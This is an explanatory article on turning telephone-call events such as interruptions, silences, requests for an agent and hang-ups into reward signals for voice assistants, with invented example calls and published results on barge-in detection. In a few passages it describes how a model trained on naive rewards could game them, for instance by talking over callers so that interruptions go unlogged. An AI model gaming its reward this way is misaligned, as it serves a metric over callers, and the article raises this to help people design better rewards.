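# Interruptions, silence and hang-ups as reward signals for voice assistants

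## What a voice assistant records on a call, and how the record becomes a reward

A telephone voice assistant is a computer system that answers calls, interprets what the caller says or keys in, and replies in a recorded or synthetic voice. Older assistants, called interactive voice response (IVR) systems, lead callers through fixed menus. Newer ones use a language model to compose each reply. The US Postal Service's customer line alone took more than 90 million calls in fiscal year 2020, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's review, *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021).

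The telephone system can log when a caller talks over the assistant, stays silent, asks for a person or hangs up. A developer can treat each of these acts as feedback on the assistant's previous reply, and train the assistant to give replies that draw fewer bad reactions. (A reply here is what the assistant says in one turn, which telephone engineers call a prompt.) It is hard to tell which reactions are bad, because callers hang up when the system has failed them but also when they have what they called for.

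### One call about a late parcel

The following call is invented. Ruth's parcel should have come on Tuesday. It is now Thursday, and she rings the carrier.

| Seconds | On the line | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The system answers | Caller's number, start of call |
| 2.3–5.0 | "Hello, parcel line. How can I help?" | Reply 1, start and stop |
| 5.8–8.6 | Ruth: "My parcel should have come on Tuesday." | Speech detected; recognised words |
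| 10.0–14.0 | "Please say or key in the last four digits of your tracking number." | Reply 2, start and stop |
| 19.0 | Ruth is looking for the delivery card | No-input timeout |
| 19.5–23.0 | "Sorry, I didn't hear anything. Please give me the last four digits." | Reply 3, start and stop |
| 27.0–29.0 | Ruth keys in 7302 | Four key presses |
| 30.4–37.0 | "Your parcel is at the depot. It will arrive tomorrow between nine and one. If nobody is…" | Reply 4, start; cut off after 6.6 seconds; words played so far |
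| 36.8–37.8 | Ruth: "Tomorrow, okay." | Speech detected during reply 4; recognised words |
| 39.2–41.0 | "Would you like a text…" | Reply 5, start; cut off |
| 41.0 | Ruth hangs up | Call ended by the caller |

Real platforms store much the same things. Nuance's *Call logging*, part of the manual for a commercial telephone platform, lists the caller's number, the name of each dialogue step, the delay before the first prompt, and the delay between the end of the caller's input and the next prompt. In the manual's sample log, the two delays are 2,316 and 1,394 milliseconds. The delays in Ruth's call are rounded from these figures.

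According to Microsoft's documentation, a platform running VoiceXML, a markup language for telephone dialogues, raises a no-input event when it detects neither speech nor a key press within a set time. Nuance's *Prompt and collect properties* gives a default of five seconds, the limit Ruth ran into. Nuance's *Information events* lists a separate "no match" event for speech that fits none of the expected answers. If Ruth had muttered "hang on, where's that card", the log might well have shown a no-match instead of a timeout, even though the delay and its cause were the same.

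Ruth's "Tomorrow, okay" is a barge-in, meaning the caller starts speaking while the assistant is still talking. Twilio's Conversation Relay service connects phone calls to a developer's own program. When a caller interrupts, the service sends that program the words played up to that moment and the milliseconds of playback. This record places Ruth's interruption after "tomorrow between nine and one", so she had heard the delivery time before she spoke.

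VoiceXML also has a standard hang-up event. Nuance's *Post-call processing after hangup* explains how an application can catch this event and write a final log entry after the caller has gone.

All of these entries depend on settings. If a developer switches barge-in off, no reply is cut short, however impatient the callers are. Twilio's *Changelog* (2026) describes a new option that keeps "yeah" and "uh-huh" from stopping playback, which can lower the count of interruptions with no change in how callers behave. Detectors can also mistake a cough or a television for an interruption and log it as one. Under any settings, the log omits some facts, such as that Ruth was looking for a card at 19 seconds or that she was content when she hung up.

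### Chains and full-duplex models

The quality of the log also depends on how the developer built the assistant. One common design is a chain of three programs: a speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Silence is usually the cue that the caller has finished. Twilio lets developers set the wait after speech ends to between 600 and 5,000 milliseconds. A short wait may cause the assistant to start replying while Ruth is only drawing breath, but a long one slows every exchange. Because the programs pass text to one another, the recognised words and the replies are readily available to anyone who wants to learn from calls.

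Full-duplex models don't take fixed turns. They listen while they speak, and at short intervals they produce either a bit of speech or silence. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted speech models that wait for a complete turn into full-duplex models that work in chunks as short as 80 milliseconds. They trained the models on ordinary dialogues laid out on a timeline, with the user interrupting at half of the transitions and markers for when the model should stop and start speaking.

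With 80-millisecond chunks, the full-duplex version of Qwen3-Omni, an existing speech model, began its reply about half a second after the user finished. But when test speakers paused mid-sentence, it stayed quiet only 21.3% of the time. Chunks of about one second raised that figure to 61.6% but lengthened the reply delay to 1.38 seconds. The conversion to full duplex reduced the model's general ability. On VoiceBench, which tests spoken question answering, reasoning and instruction following, the 80-millisecond version scored 70.1, compared with 86.8 for the original.

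These results come from a benchmark, not telephone calls, but the pause figure is relevant to call logs. If an assistant starts talking in the middle of a caller's sentence and the caller carries on, the two voices overlap, and a simple detector may record a barge-in by the caller that the assistant caused. The models in *D2* also process the caller's audio directly, without transcribing it first, so a developer who wants the caller's words has to run a separate speech recogniser alongside.

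### Policy, reward, reward model, preference pair

The policy is the rule or model that chooses what the assistant says or does next. At 30.4 seconds into Ruth's call, the policy could have chosen a reply with only the delivery time, but it chose a longer one with instructions in case nobody was home.

A reward is a number that scores such choices, and training adjusts the policy to raise that number. Suppose the developer sets the reward at minus one for any reply that a caller talks over and at zero for all others. Because this reward depends only on whether the caller talks over the reply, reply 4 gets minus one and training makes replies like it rarer, even though it gave Ruth exactly what she called for.

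Often nobody has scored most of the calls, so developers train a reward model on examples with known scores and use it to predict the rest. Telephone engineers built something close to this long before language models. *A Handsome Set of Metrics to Measure Utterance Classification Performance* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2009) describes work in which experts listened to whole calls and rated from 1 to 5 how well the system had treated the caller. The group then trained a predictor to estimate the rating from countable events such as recognition errors, requests for an operator and hang-ups. After training on several hundred calls, the predictor was nearly as accurate as a human. The group also found identical calls that one expert rated 1 and another rated 5, so human accuracy is a looser standard than it sounds. They used the ratings to measure and tune their systems, not to train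 a policy that composes replies.

Much current work replaces scores with preference pairs, which are two replies to the same situation with one marked as better. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) took recorded telephone conversations and had their model generate ten candidate replies at each turn. A language model scored each candidate from 0 to 10 for coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation. High-scoring replies that were not repetitive became the preferred examples, and low-scoring or repetitive replies became the rejected ones. With further pairs for sound quality, intelligibility and emotion, the set came to about 166,000 pairs. Training on a pair makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and a frozen copy of the original model is used to keep the trained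 model from drifting far from it.

No caller had any part in those judgements, and replacing the judge with callers is difficult. The judge could compare ten replies to the same moment, but Ruth heard only one, so nobody knows whether she would have let a shorter version of reply 4 run to its end. To get a preference pair from real calls, a developer has to either find another caller who heard a different reply at the same point and assume the two callers were alike, or assign replies at random so that differences between callers average out.

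### Why not just ask the callers?

Developers accept this because few callers answer the obvious alternative, a satisfaction survey. Manderscheid and Lee (2023), in *Predicting Customer Satisfaction with Soft Labels for Ordinal Classification*, studied 691 call centres with human agents. The share of callers who answered the survey was 0.3% at the 10th percentile of those centres and 8% at the 90th. The Postal Service received about 694,000 completed surveys on its automated line in the year of the 90 million calls. That is fewer than one for every hundred calls, but it is not a response rate, because the Inspector General doesn't report how many callers were invited to take the survey.

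The few customers who answer surveys are also unrepresentative. Of roughly 296,000 ratings in Manderscheid and Lee's data, 222,000 were fives and 39,000 were ones, leaving only about one in nine in between. They attribute this to the effort a survey takes, which delighted or furious customers are more willing to make. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to estimate how satisfied the customers who gave no rating were. They used a language model to score 8,880 customer contacts at a consumer-goods firm, of which only 537 (about 6%) came with a rating. The surveyed contacts averaged 3.62 out of 5, while the model's estimate over all contacts was 2.91. The size of this gap is uncertain because Hong and Potteiger work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, the contacts mix chats with voice calls, and the model's scores matched customers' own ratings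 only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.65). But the gap does suggest that surveys can overstate satisfaction with a service as well as miss most of its users.

Behavioural data has neither of these gaps. Every call produces some, because even a caller who would never answer a survey speaks, waits or hangs up. Ruth's 41 seconds on the line produced a timeout, a barge-in and a hang-up without the company asking her for anything. Interpreting these events takes more effort than collecting them.

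### Two readings for every event

Ruth's call went well, but a developer who took every event as a complaint would count three failures in it. The table gives one unfavourable and one harmless reading for each event. It also includes a request for a human, which Ruth did not make. Such a request would appear in the log as a word such as "agent" or as a press of zero.

| Event | Reading as failure | Reading as success, or neutral |
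|---|---|---|
| Barge-in | The reply is wrong or too long, and the caller wants it to stop | The caller has heard enough to go on and answers early |
| Silence | The caller did not understand the question | The caller is looking for a tracking number |
| Request for a human | The assistant has failed to help | The caller never wanted to use an automated system, or the matter needs a person |
| Hang-up | The caller gives up | The caller has the answer and skips the closing words |

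Suendermann and colleagues described the last two rows in 2009. They wrote that many callers may dislike automated systems and ask for a person or hang up however well the system works, and that a caller who hangs up may do so because the problem is solved. They found call length just as hard to interpret, since a long call can come from redundant questions or from a system good enough to keep people using it. The Postal Service's figures support the neutral reading of a request for a human in at least some cases. For matters that need specialist staff, the automated line often handled fewer than 5% of calls without a transfer, and the Inspector General counted those transfers in the system's favour because they took callers to people who could help.

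### Contained is not the same as resolved

A resolved call is one after which the caller's need is met, regardless of what is logged. Containment is the share of calls that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not they are resolved.

Suppose two more people ring the parcel line that Thursday. Owen's call runs exactly like Ruth's, down to the "Tomorrow, okay" and the hang-up at 41 seconds. But Owen needed a different day because he will be at work tomorrow, so he has given up on the assistant and plans to drive to the depot. Farida asks for a person, and an agent rebooks her delivery in two minutes. Two of the three calls are contained (Ruth's and Owen's) and two are resolved (Ruth's and Farida's), so the two rates are equal even though they count different calls. A reward based on containment would reward the assistant for Owen's call and penalise it for Farida's. A reward computed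 only from the call log could not distinguish Owen's call from Ruth's, because their logs are identical.

Containment is popular partly because it saves money. The Inspector General estimated that an agent's time on a package-tracking call cost about $5.91, and that the system saved close to $69 million in 2020 by containing nearly 12 million of these calls. The Postal Service's containment rate rose from 62% in fiscal 2018 to 78% in the first eight months of fiscal 2021, against a target of 80%. The rate counted every call that did not go to an agent, including those where the caller hung up before getting an answer, and the Inspector General concluded that it overstated the system's performance. Nearly four in ten respondents to the 2020 survey had not resolved their issue in the system.

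The Postal Service also already had data separating callers who stayed on the line for a recorded thank-you message from callers who hung up before it. The second group, which would include both Ruth and Owen, made up most of the contained calls.

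## Checking that the caller really interrupted

Ruth did talk over reply 4, so the barge-in in her log was a real interruption. Many others come from a television, an echo or a remark to someone else in the room. A developer has to remove these false barge-ins before learning from interruptions, because they aren't evidence about the replies they cut off.

### From sound to stop

While a reply plays, the platform keeps monitoring the caller's audio. Most of this sound is background noise, plus whatever echo cancellation has left of the assistant's own voice. A speech detector compares the sound with a threshold, called the noise floor, and treats anything louder as the start of speech. Nuance's *Using barge-in* explains that the platform raises the noise floor at first and then lets it fall back, because leftover echo is strongest at the beginning of a call.

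A setting determines what speech stops the reply. By default, the platform stops it as soon as it detects any speech, before the recogniser identifies the words. In "selective" mode, the reply stops only if the recogniser detects a listed word or phrase, such as "I'd like to exit, please". A third mode, "hotword", also limits how long the phrase may last.

An assistant that stops on any speech stops quickly, but a cough can trigger it. One that stops only on keywords won't stop for a cough, but it wouldn't have stopped for Ruth either, because "Tomorrow, okay" is unlikely to be on a keyword list. Reply 4 would have run to its end, and the log would show no cut-off. Barge-in counts from the two modes are therefore not comparable.

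Bekal, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Device Directedness with Contextual Cues for Spoken Dialog Systems*, divide the task into detecting speech, verifying that the caller meant to interrupt, and recovering if the caller did not. By default, the assistant stops its reply before verifying the interruption. If the recogniser then cannot interpret the sound, the assistant typically apologises and asks the caller to repeat what they said, even though they said nothing.

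### How often the alarm is false

In *Duplex Conversation*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined past calls to Alibaba's automated customer service. The system stopped talking whenever its speech recogniser produced words with confidence above a threshold. Only 11% of these triggers were real requests to interrupt. The rule was stricter than stopping at any sound, but speech from a television could still trigger it.

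Lin and colleagues sort the false triggers into four causes:

- The caller speaks without wanting to take over, as with a greeting or an "mm-hm". Linguists call such listening noises backchannels.
- The line picks up noise, including other people's voices.
- The assistant's own voice comes back as an echo.
- The assistant starts its reply before the caller has finished, and the caller's last word cuts it off.

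Even near-silence can set off a detector. Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, played 300 ten-second clips containing little more than breathing or microphone hiss to a plain speech detector, which fired on 159 of them. It also fired on 37 of 200 clips of sounds such as rain and typing. (Detectors make the opposite error as well and miss real speech, which then looks like silence in the log.)

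### Detectors that use both words and sound

To replace the rule, Lin and colleagues trained a detector on up to five seconds of the caller's latest audio, the recognised words and the text of the assistant's previous reply. They had 10,000 labelled clips, 10,000 noise clips and 100,000 unlabelled ones. The detector found 86% of the real interruptions in the test set (its recall), and 91% of the triggers it accepted were real (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 88.7, compared with 47.7 for a version using only the words and 76.3 for one using only the audio. The labels were only about 90% accurate. Their reported live trial measured response delay, so we don't know how many false barge-ins the detector prevented in service.

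Bekal and colleagues, at Amazon's cloud division, studied the narrower problem of whether the caller is speaking to the assistant at all. In one example, the assistant offers a sedan and the user says, "Can you get me a coffee?" They collected 12,000 pairs of assistant questions and user responses in homes, cars, malls and streets, half of them true interruptions. A plain speech detector barely beat chance, with an average recall of 51.6% across the two classes. A model given audio and recognised words reached an F1 of 73.6. The best system had learned some language from paired speech and text, and was also given the assistant's question and the expected type of answer. It reached an F1 of 81.3 without waiting for a transcript.

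In this study, the recogniser's words were more useful than basic audio features (72.5 against 61.3), the reverse of the Alibaba result, probably because the mix of false triggers was different. Audio features help identify noise, but the words help show that a clearly spoken request for coffee wasn't meant for the assistant. Developers should therefore find out what causes false barge-ins on their own lines before choosing a detector. Bekal's participants were also acting, choosing from a list of unrelated remarks, and real side talk may be harder to spot.

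### Pause, continue or resume

A system can also make its mistakes less disruptive. *Continuously Predicting and Processing Barge-in During a Live Spoken Dialogue Task* (Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that pauses its reply when it detects what seems to be a real interruption, and resumes if it turns out not to be one.

As sound comes in, the recogniser produces a series of guesses, each scored by how likely it is to remain unchanged as more sound arrives. If a guess's score reaches a threshold, the assistant pauses its reply. If no further guess reaches the threshold within a set time, initially one second, the assistant resumes from slightly before the break ("sixty – sixty one c"). If the recogniser finishes and the result moves the conversation forward, the assistant answers it. Otherwise, it continues its reply without apologising.

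Both settings adapt to noise on the line. Each time a reply has to resume, the score threshold, which starts at zero, rises by 0.17 and the waiting time falls by a tenth of a second. Replies that play without a pause gradually undo these changes. In a sample from the study, background noise produced guesses scoring between 0.08 and 0.19, and a caller saying "sixty one a" produced guesses scoring between 0.40 and 0.54. After two resumptions the threshold is 0.34, which rejects all the guesses from noise and accepts all those from speech. After three it is 0.51, which also rejects most of the guesses from speech. A noisy line therefore makes the system slower to stop for a real interruption.

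Members of the public used the system on a Pittsburgh bus information line in late 2011 and early 2012. It took 892 calls, and a standard system that stopped on any detected speech took 1,027. Among the overlaps that Selfridge and colleagues could analyse, the new system wrongly paused its reply in 39%, while stopping on any speech would have done so in 64%. The new system also paused correctly less often, in 26% of these overlaps compared with 36%.

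When a step of the call, such as naming the route, contained a barge-in that the system could not understand, callers hung up in 33% of cases with the new system and 48% with the standard one. In steps without such a barge-in, the rates were 7.6% and 8.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the standard system allowed barge-in at fewer points, but it suggests that some callers hung up because of how the assistant reacted to noise. A reward that penalises both barge-ins and hang-ups would penalise such a call twice for the same noise, such as a television.

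Calls with barge-ins were slower and less successful than calls without. Selfridge and colleagues concluded that barge-ins more often indicated a difficult environment than an eager caller. But their system checks only whether it can use the speech, not where the speech came from. Discarding every barge-in that the recogniser can't process would also discard real interruptions by callers whose speech it handles badly.

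### How well current models do

Newer models are better at this, though they often reduce one error by increasing the other. In a test that Xia and colleagues built from recorded human conversations, noise and near-silence, the plain speech detector had a false interruption rate of 84%. Their own model had a rate of 12.4% and took about 0.4 seconds to respond to a real interruption. Moshi, an open full-duplex model, stopped wrongly in 1% of the English conversations but needed 2.5 seconds to stop when it should. The measure is strict because it also counts a stop as false if it comes during an opening "mm-hm" that leads into a real interruption.

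*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open full-duplex models on recorded interruptions and backchannels, and measured how often each model stopped speaking within two seconds. Lychee-FD stopped for 85.3% of interruptions but also for 50.5% of backchannels. BayLing-Duplex stopped for 76.0% of interruptions and 79.5% of backchannels, so it did not distinguish between them.

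Reward training can change how readily a model stops without improving its ability to distinguish interruptions from backchannels. Moshika, a version of Moshi, stopped for 47.2% of interruptions and 27.1% of backchannels. After reward training by its developer, Kyutai, it stopped for 59.4% and 40.7%. Hu and colleagues then tried a different method, which calculates the chance of a correct stop directly from the model's probabilities instead of estimating it from sample runs. With this method, Lychee-FD stopped for 95.9% of interruptions and 12.8% of backchannels.

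A full-duplex model controls when it stops talking. If the log counts a barge-in only when a reply breaks off, a model penalized for barge-ins can improve its score by talking over callers who interrupt. A separate detector that stays fixed during training should count the barge-ins instead.

Commercial models have the same weakness. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime. All four stopped for every real interruption, though the test set no deadline and their median delays ranged from 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. They kept talking in only 57% to 73% of the cases where they should have.

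Those cases are a mix of backchannels, background voices and remarks to someone else. The ten open and commercial models in this part of the test averaged between 85% and 91% success on each type of backchannel, but only about 73% overall. Most of the wrong stops must therefore have come from speech meant for somebody else. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) responds to such speech less often than the systems it is compared with, but it also responds to real interruptions less often than Moshi and another open model, Freeze-Omni.

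Ruth's "Tomorrow, okay" is hard to classify even for a person. *DuplexAct* has a category for cases where the listener says something like "I see" because the point is clear, and the assistant should keep talking but finish quickly. Models that kept talking in these cases shortened their reply only 4.5% of the time.

### What a penalty on every trigger teaches

Among 1,000 triggers with the same mix as Alibaba's, 110 would be real interruptions. If 40% of those happened because the reply had failed, a reward of minus one for every trigger would penalise 1,000 replies, of which 44 were interrupted because they had failed. The 40% is invented; finding the true share takes evidence about why callers interrupt, such as the Kyoto bus data discussed below.

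A detector helps, but less than its test scores suggest. If half the clips in Lin and colleagues' test set were real interruptions, their figures imply that the detector wrongly accepts about 8% of false triggers. Out of the 1,000 triggers, it would then accept 95 of the 110 real ones and 73 of the 890 false ones. Only 56% of the accepted triggers would be real, compared with 91% in the test, because false triggers are more common in live traffic. The detector would raise the share of penalties that are deserved from 4.4% to 23% (38 of 168).

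The errors also affect some replies more than others. Suppose the parcel line gives the same reply on 1,000 quiet calls and 1,000 noisy ones, and 20 callers in each group really interrupt. Noise adds 10 false triggers on the quiet calls and 160 on the noisy ones, so the average reward is −0.03 in the first group and −0.18 in the second. If people who ask for the nearest parcel shop mostly call from the street, replies about parcel shops will score badly however good they are.

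Assigning wordings to calls at random keeps noisy lines from biasing the comparison, since each wording gets a similar share of them. It does not correct for reply length, because a longer reply gives noise more time to trigger the detector. If noise has a 2% chance of triggering it in each second, a six-second reply has about an 11% chance of a false barge-in and a twelve-second reply about 22%. The shorter reply will therefore earn a higher reward on average, even if no caller objects to the longer one.

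### What to log

Logging faults prevented Selfridge and colleagues from reporting how many of their barge-ins were real. A developer who keeps the right data can check each trigger after the call using the whole recording, whereas a live detector has only a fraction of a second to decide.

| Log entry | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Audio from both sides on one clock, from before the trigger to several seconds after | Echo, breathing, background voices |
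| Barge-in mode, thresholds and detector version | Changes in the count that come from settings |
| Every interim recognition result, with its score and time | Noise, which tends to produce low scores |
| Time at which the caller last stopped speaking | A reply that began too early |
| Words played before the trigger | What the caller had heard by then |
| Whether the reply stopped, paused or resumed, and what the caller said next | "Mm-hm" and remarks to someone else |
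| Noise level before the reply, and earlier triggers in the call | A noisy line |

Audio and text need separate timestamps. In the Alibaba deployment, the text arrived 300 to 600 milliseconds after the sound, a delay that can make an interruption appear a word or two too late in the reply. Nuance lets developers insert marks in recorded prompts and see which mark played last and how long ago. In Nuance's example, a developer uses this information to work out whether a caller had heard an advertisement before speaking.

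When a trigger proves false, the developer should treat the reply's score as missing, not zero. A zero would mean that the caller let the reply finish, but the noise may have cut the reply off before the caller could react.

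## Working out why a caller interrupted

After a developer removes the false barge-ins, some of the remaining interruptions are complaints and others show that the reply helped. Ruth talked over reply 4 because she had heard her delivery time, but another caller might do so because the assistant has looked up the wrong parcel. A developer has to find out why each of them interrupted in order to learn from the second caller without penalising the reply that helped Ruth.

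### Three reasons to talk over a reply

Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), in *SpokenUS*, describe a simulated caller for testing voice assistants. To make it interrupt as people do, they gave it three reasons for a barge-in:

- Correcting an error. The assistant starts to confirm a booking for two people, and the caller says it's three.
- Asking for clarification. The assistant says that a place is nearby, and the caller asks for the address.
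- Saving time. The assistant starts to report that a booking has succeeded, and the caller says thank you.

The reasons come from a classification in Khouzaimi and Laroche (2015), *Turn-taking phenomena in incremental dialogue systems*. It sorts changes of speaker by how much the first speaker has got across and how much the second one adds. The first speaker may have said something unintelligible, something that doesn't fit the situation (such as asking to fly from a city with no airport), or enough to act on. The second may just say "aha", repeat a detail or give an explanation. In one example, a listener who has heard enough says "Ok, Sunday", which is very close to Ruth's "Tomorrow, okay". In the accompanying experiments, the machine interrupted the user for these reasons, while Lee and colleagues applied them to users who interrupt the machine.

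If a caller interrupts to correct the assistant, the assistant has made a mistake, though possibly in an earlier turn. If the caller asks for clarification, the reply was vague or left something out. A caller who interrupts to save time is not complaining about the part they heard, but they may not have needed the rest (the next section covers reply length).

Neither paper shows how common each reason is among real callers. Khouzaimi and Laroche used simulated users. Lee and colleagues had a language model write interruptions into existing dialogues, choosing evenly among seven combinations of reason and style. Three of the seven were for saving time, so the share of interruptions with that reason reflects the study's design. The assistants in the original dialogues had made no mistakes, so the language model also had to insert wrong details for the callers to correct.

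Lee and colleagues report that barge-ins occur in up to 25% of responses, citing Witt (2015), *Modeling user response timings in spoken dialog systems*. To learn how many of these are complaints, a developer has to look at when callers interrupt and which callers do it.

### Callers wait until they can answer

Heins, Franzke and colleagues (1997), in *Turn-Taking as a Design Principle for Barge-In in Spoken Language Systems*, studied the timing of interruptions. They invited 20 adults who had never used speech recognition to a laboratory furnished like a living room. Each completed 18 to 20 tasks with a telephone service for blocking unwanted calls, such as turning it on until ten in the evening. The researchers told half the participants that they could interrupt the service.

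The instruction made little difference. Participants who received it interrupted in 50% of their interactions and the others in 42% (46% overall), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups first interrupted after about three and a half interactions. Some of the uninformed participants may have learned that they could interrupt from a reminder the system played after a silence.

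One of the service's most common replies was "To confirm, say OKAY. To cancel, say cancel." A caller who wants to confirm can interrupt as soon as the assistant says "OKAY", but one who wants to cancel doesn't learn what to say until the last word, when it is too late to interrupt.

The participants' timing followed this pattern closely. Of 872 barge-ins, 788 came at the end of a phrase, and 589 of those came directly after the assistant said the word that the participant then repeated. No participant spoke before the assistant had offered the option they wanted, even though they each heard this confirmation sixteen times on average. If they had interrupted only out of impatience, some would have said "okay" sooner. Heins and colleagues concluded that people talk to the machine as they do in ordinary conversation, and speak at the first natural break after they know what to say.

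The study probably makes interruptions look more benign than they are on a public line. The recogniser was right 94% of the time, so participants had few errors to correct, and the menus gave them the exact words to use. Even so, the timing shows how a barge-in penalty can reward a worse reply. Suppose 100 callers hear the confirmation, 90 want to confirm, and half of those who hear their option first interrupt. Then 45 callers interrupt if "OKAY" comes first, but only 5 if "cancel" does. With a reward of −1 per barge-in, putting "cancel" first raises the average reward from −0.45 to −0.05, even though 90 callers then have to sit through an option they don't want.

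### Regular callers in Kyoto

*Analyzing Temporal Transition of Real User's Behaviors in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno, 2007) covers 7,988 calls that members of the public made to a Kyoto bus information line over 34 months. Callers named a stop, a destination or a route, and the system told them where their bus was. Of the 29,580 utterances in these calls, 26.8% were barge-ins. The recogniser got the important words right in 49.6% of the barge-ins, compared with 82.8% of the utterances that came after a complete reply.

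Komatani and colleagues counted a barge-in whenever a reply did not play to its end, so their total includes false ones. They attribute many of the recognition failures to background noise, breathing, and newcomers who didn't know when to speak. The results differed greatly between callers who interrupted rarely and those who did it often:

| Barge-ins as a share of the caller's utterances | Number of barge-ins | Share the recogniser got right |
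|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 2,157 | 18.9% |
| 20–40% | 1,794 | 48.0% |
| 40–60% | 2,482 | 64.5% |
| 60–80% | 1,453 | 73.3% |
| Over 80% | 54 | 3.7% |

Komatani and colleagues infer that callers who interrupted often did so on purpose, while most barge-ins by callers who rarely interrupted were accidental. The few callers with barge-in rates above 80% are an exception, because nearly all of their barge-ins were background noise.

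These figures can't replace the invented 40% used earlier for the share of real interruptions that a failed reply causes, because recognition accuracy doesn't show why a caller interrupted. A recogniser can understand an angry correction. But the figures do give a hint, because 68% of the 3,937 barge-ins that the recogniser got right came from callers who interrupted with 40% to 80% of their utterances. People who talk over a bus information line that often, and keep ringing it, are more likely to be saving time than objecting to every reply.

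### Why successful callers interrupt more

Komatani and colleagues traced how behaviour changed among the twelve people who had used the Kyoto line more than 50 times. Three of them interrupted in almost none of their early calls, but their overall interruption rates were 49%, 60% and 74%. These three got the right bus information in 93% to 98% of their calls. The system had recognised the speech of the caller with the 74% rate accurately from the start.

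Callers who had trouble at first tended to hear the replies out. One such caller's recognition accuracy began at about 18% and averaged 78% over the whole period, but their barge-in rate stayed at 17%. Komatani and colleagues suggest that people learning such a system first learn to make themselves understood, and only then look for shortcuts.

Regular callers can take the shortcuts because they already know the questions. The Kyoto system asked much the same ones in every call, so a regular who heard "Where will you…" could already answer "Arashiyama". Khouzaimi and Laroche built this behaviour into their simulated users, setting by hand the point in each question where someone familiar with it would cut in. They found that cutting in helped in long, repetitive dialogues. Regulars also have less reason to worry about interrupting, because the recogniser has usually recognised their speech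 correctly before. The participants in the American laboratory had only one session of up to an hour and a half, which may be why none of them answered ahead of the menu.

Successful calls don't lead everyone to interrupt, however. One of the twelve callers got the right information in every call and interrupted in only 10% of them. Another interrupted in 71% of calls from the beginning, including a period when most calls failed. Twelve people is a small sample, but the evidence suggests that reliable recognition lets callers interrupt to save time, and that some of them do.

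This undermines a reward that treats interruption as annoyance. Suppose the system gets a reward of −1 for each call in which the caller interrupts. It would average −0.74 with the caller who interrupted in 74% of calls and succeeded in 98%, and −0.17 with the caller who had so much trouble at the start and succeeded in 89%. The reward would rank the service to the second caller far above that to the first, even though the first succeeded more often.

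A reward that penalizes barge-ins would also mislead a developer who compares one year with the next. If better recognition turns more callers into confident regulars, barge-ins increase and the reward falls, so the improvement looks like a decline. Randomly assigning calls to the old and new versions largely avoids this, but training could still raise the reward in harmful ways, such as by rewording every question so that regulars can no longer answer early. An assistant that composes each reply afresh may vary its wording this way without any training, so its regulars may interrupt less than Kyoto's did.

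(Interruptions may still help to predict negative sentiment over a whole call, a use covered below with the design of rewards.)

### A procedure for labelling barge-ins

A developer can work out the likely reason for a barge-in from four kinds of evidence. The first three come from the call record, and the fourth comes from the caller's earlier calls.

1. The point reached in the reply. Mark the earliest point at which the caller could answer the question or had the information they rang for. In Ruth's reply 4, that point is "between nine and one". Then find the last words the caller could have reacted to, which come slightly before the interruption, because people need time to respond. Lee and colleagues allow 240 milliseconds, which they take as the average human reaction time in conversation. A newcomer who interrupts before the marked point is unlikely to be saving time, but a regular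 may know the rest by heart.

2. The caller's first words. "No" followed by a different name, number or date suggests a correction. "What?", "which one?" or "sorry?" suggests a request for clarification. An answer to the assistant's question, a thank-you or a repeated detail suggests that the caller is saving time. The question matters as well as the words, since "no" is a perfectly good answer to "Would you like a text message?"

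3. The next turn. After a correction, the caller should accept the corrected detail. After a clarification, the caller should be able to go on. After an interruption to save time, the caller should move forward without needing the part they skipped. Some of Heins and colleagues' participants interrupted a menu that they thought they knew, chose the wrong option and had to back out. They had meant to save time, but a developer who looked only at their confident first words would miss that the attempt failed.

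4. The caller's history. Use the caller's usual barge-in rate, and how well the recogniser normally understands them, to settle cases that the other evidence leaves open. In later work on caller histories, Komatani and Okuno, in *Online Error Detection of Barge-In Utterances by Using Individual Users' Utterance Histories*, used these two measures to separate barge-ins that the system had interpreted correctly from those it had not. Their method needs no manual labels. A system can estimate recognition accuracy from its own confirmations: if it asks "Will you take a bus from Shijo-Kawaramachi?" and the caller says yes, it probably heard the stop correctly.

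The developer should assign a reason for an interruption only when the caller's first words and the next turn both suggest that reason and it is compatible with how far the reply had got. If this evidence conflicts and history doesn't resolve the conflict, the developer should treat the reason as unknown and leave the interruption out of the reward. A language model can apply these rules to many calls, but people should listen to a sample and check its labels, especially for short words such as "no" and "okay" whose meaning depends on tone.

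A caller's history should never decide the label by itself. Komatani and colleagues suggest that a system could reject barge-ins from callers who rarely interrupt. On the Kyoto line, rejecting them from all callers whose barge-in rate was below 20% would have removed 1,750 misrecognised utterances, but also 407 that were recognised correctly. Those 407 may be especially useful for training, because someone who normally listens to the end probably has a good reason to interrupt. Many callers also have no usable history. The Kyoto system recorded a telephone number for only 5,927 of its 7,988 calls, and several people may share one number.

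### Three calls to the parcel line

The following calls are invented.

Piotr gives his address and asks when his parcel will come. The assistant begins, "The parcel for 14 Mill Lane will arrive on…", and he interrupts to correct the address: "No, forty Mill Lane." His first words reject a detail and replace it, and when the assistant starts again with number 40, he accepts the address and listens to the end. He hadn't yet heard the delivery day, so he wasn't interrupting because he had his answer. His three earlier calls, all without interruptions, suggest that he doesn't interrupt out of habit. The developer should attach the penalty to the recogniser's mistake one turn earlier, when it took "forty" for "fourteen". Penalising the wording of the interrupted reply could teach the assistant to stop reading addresses back, and without that check Piotr would have received the delivery day for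 somebody else's parcel.

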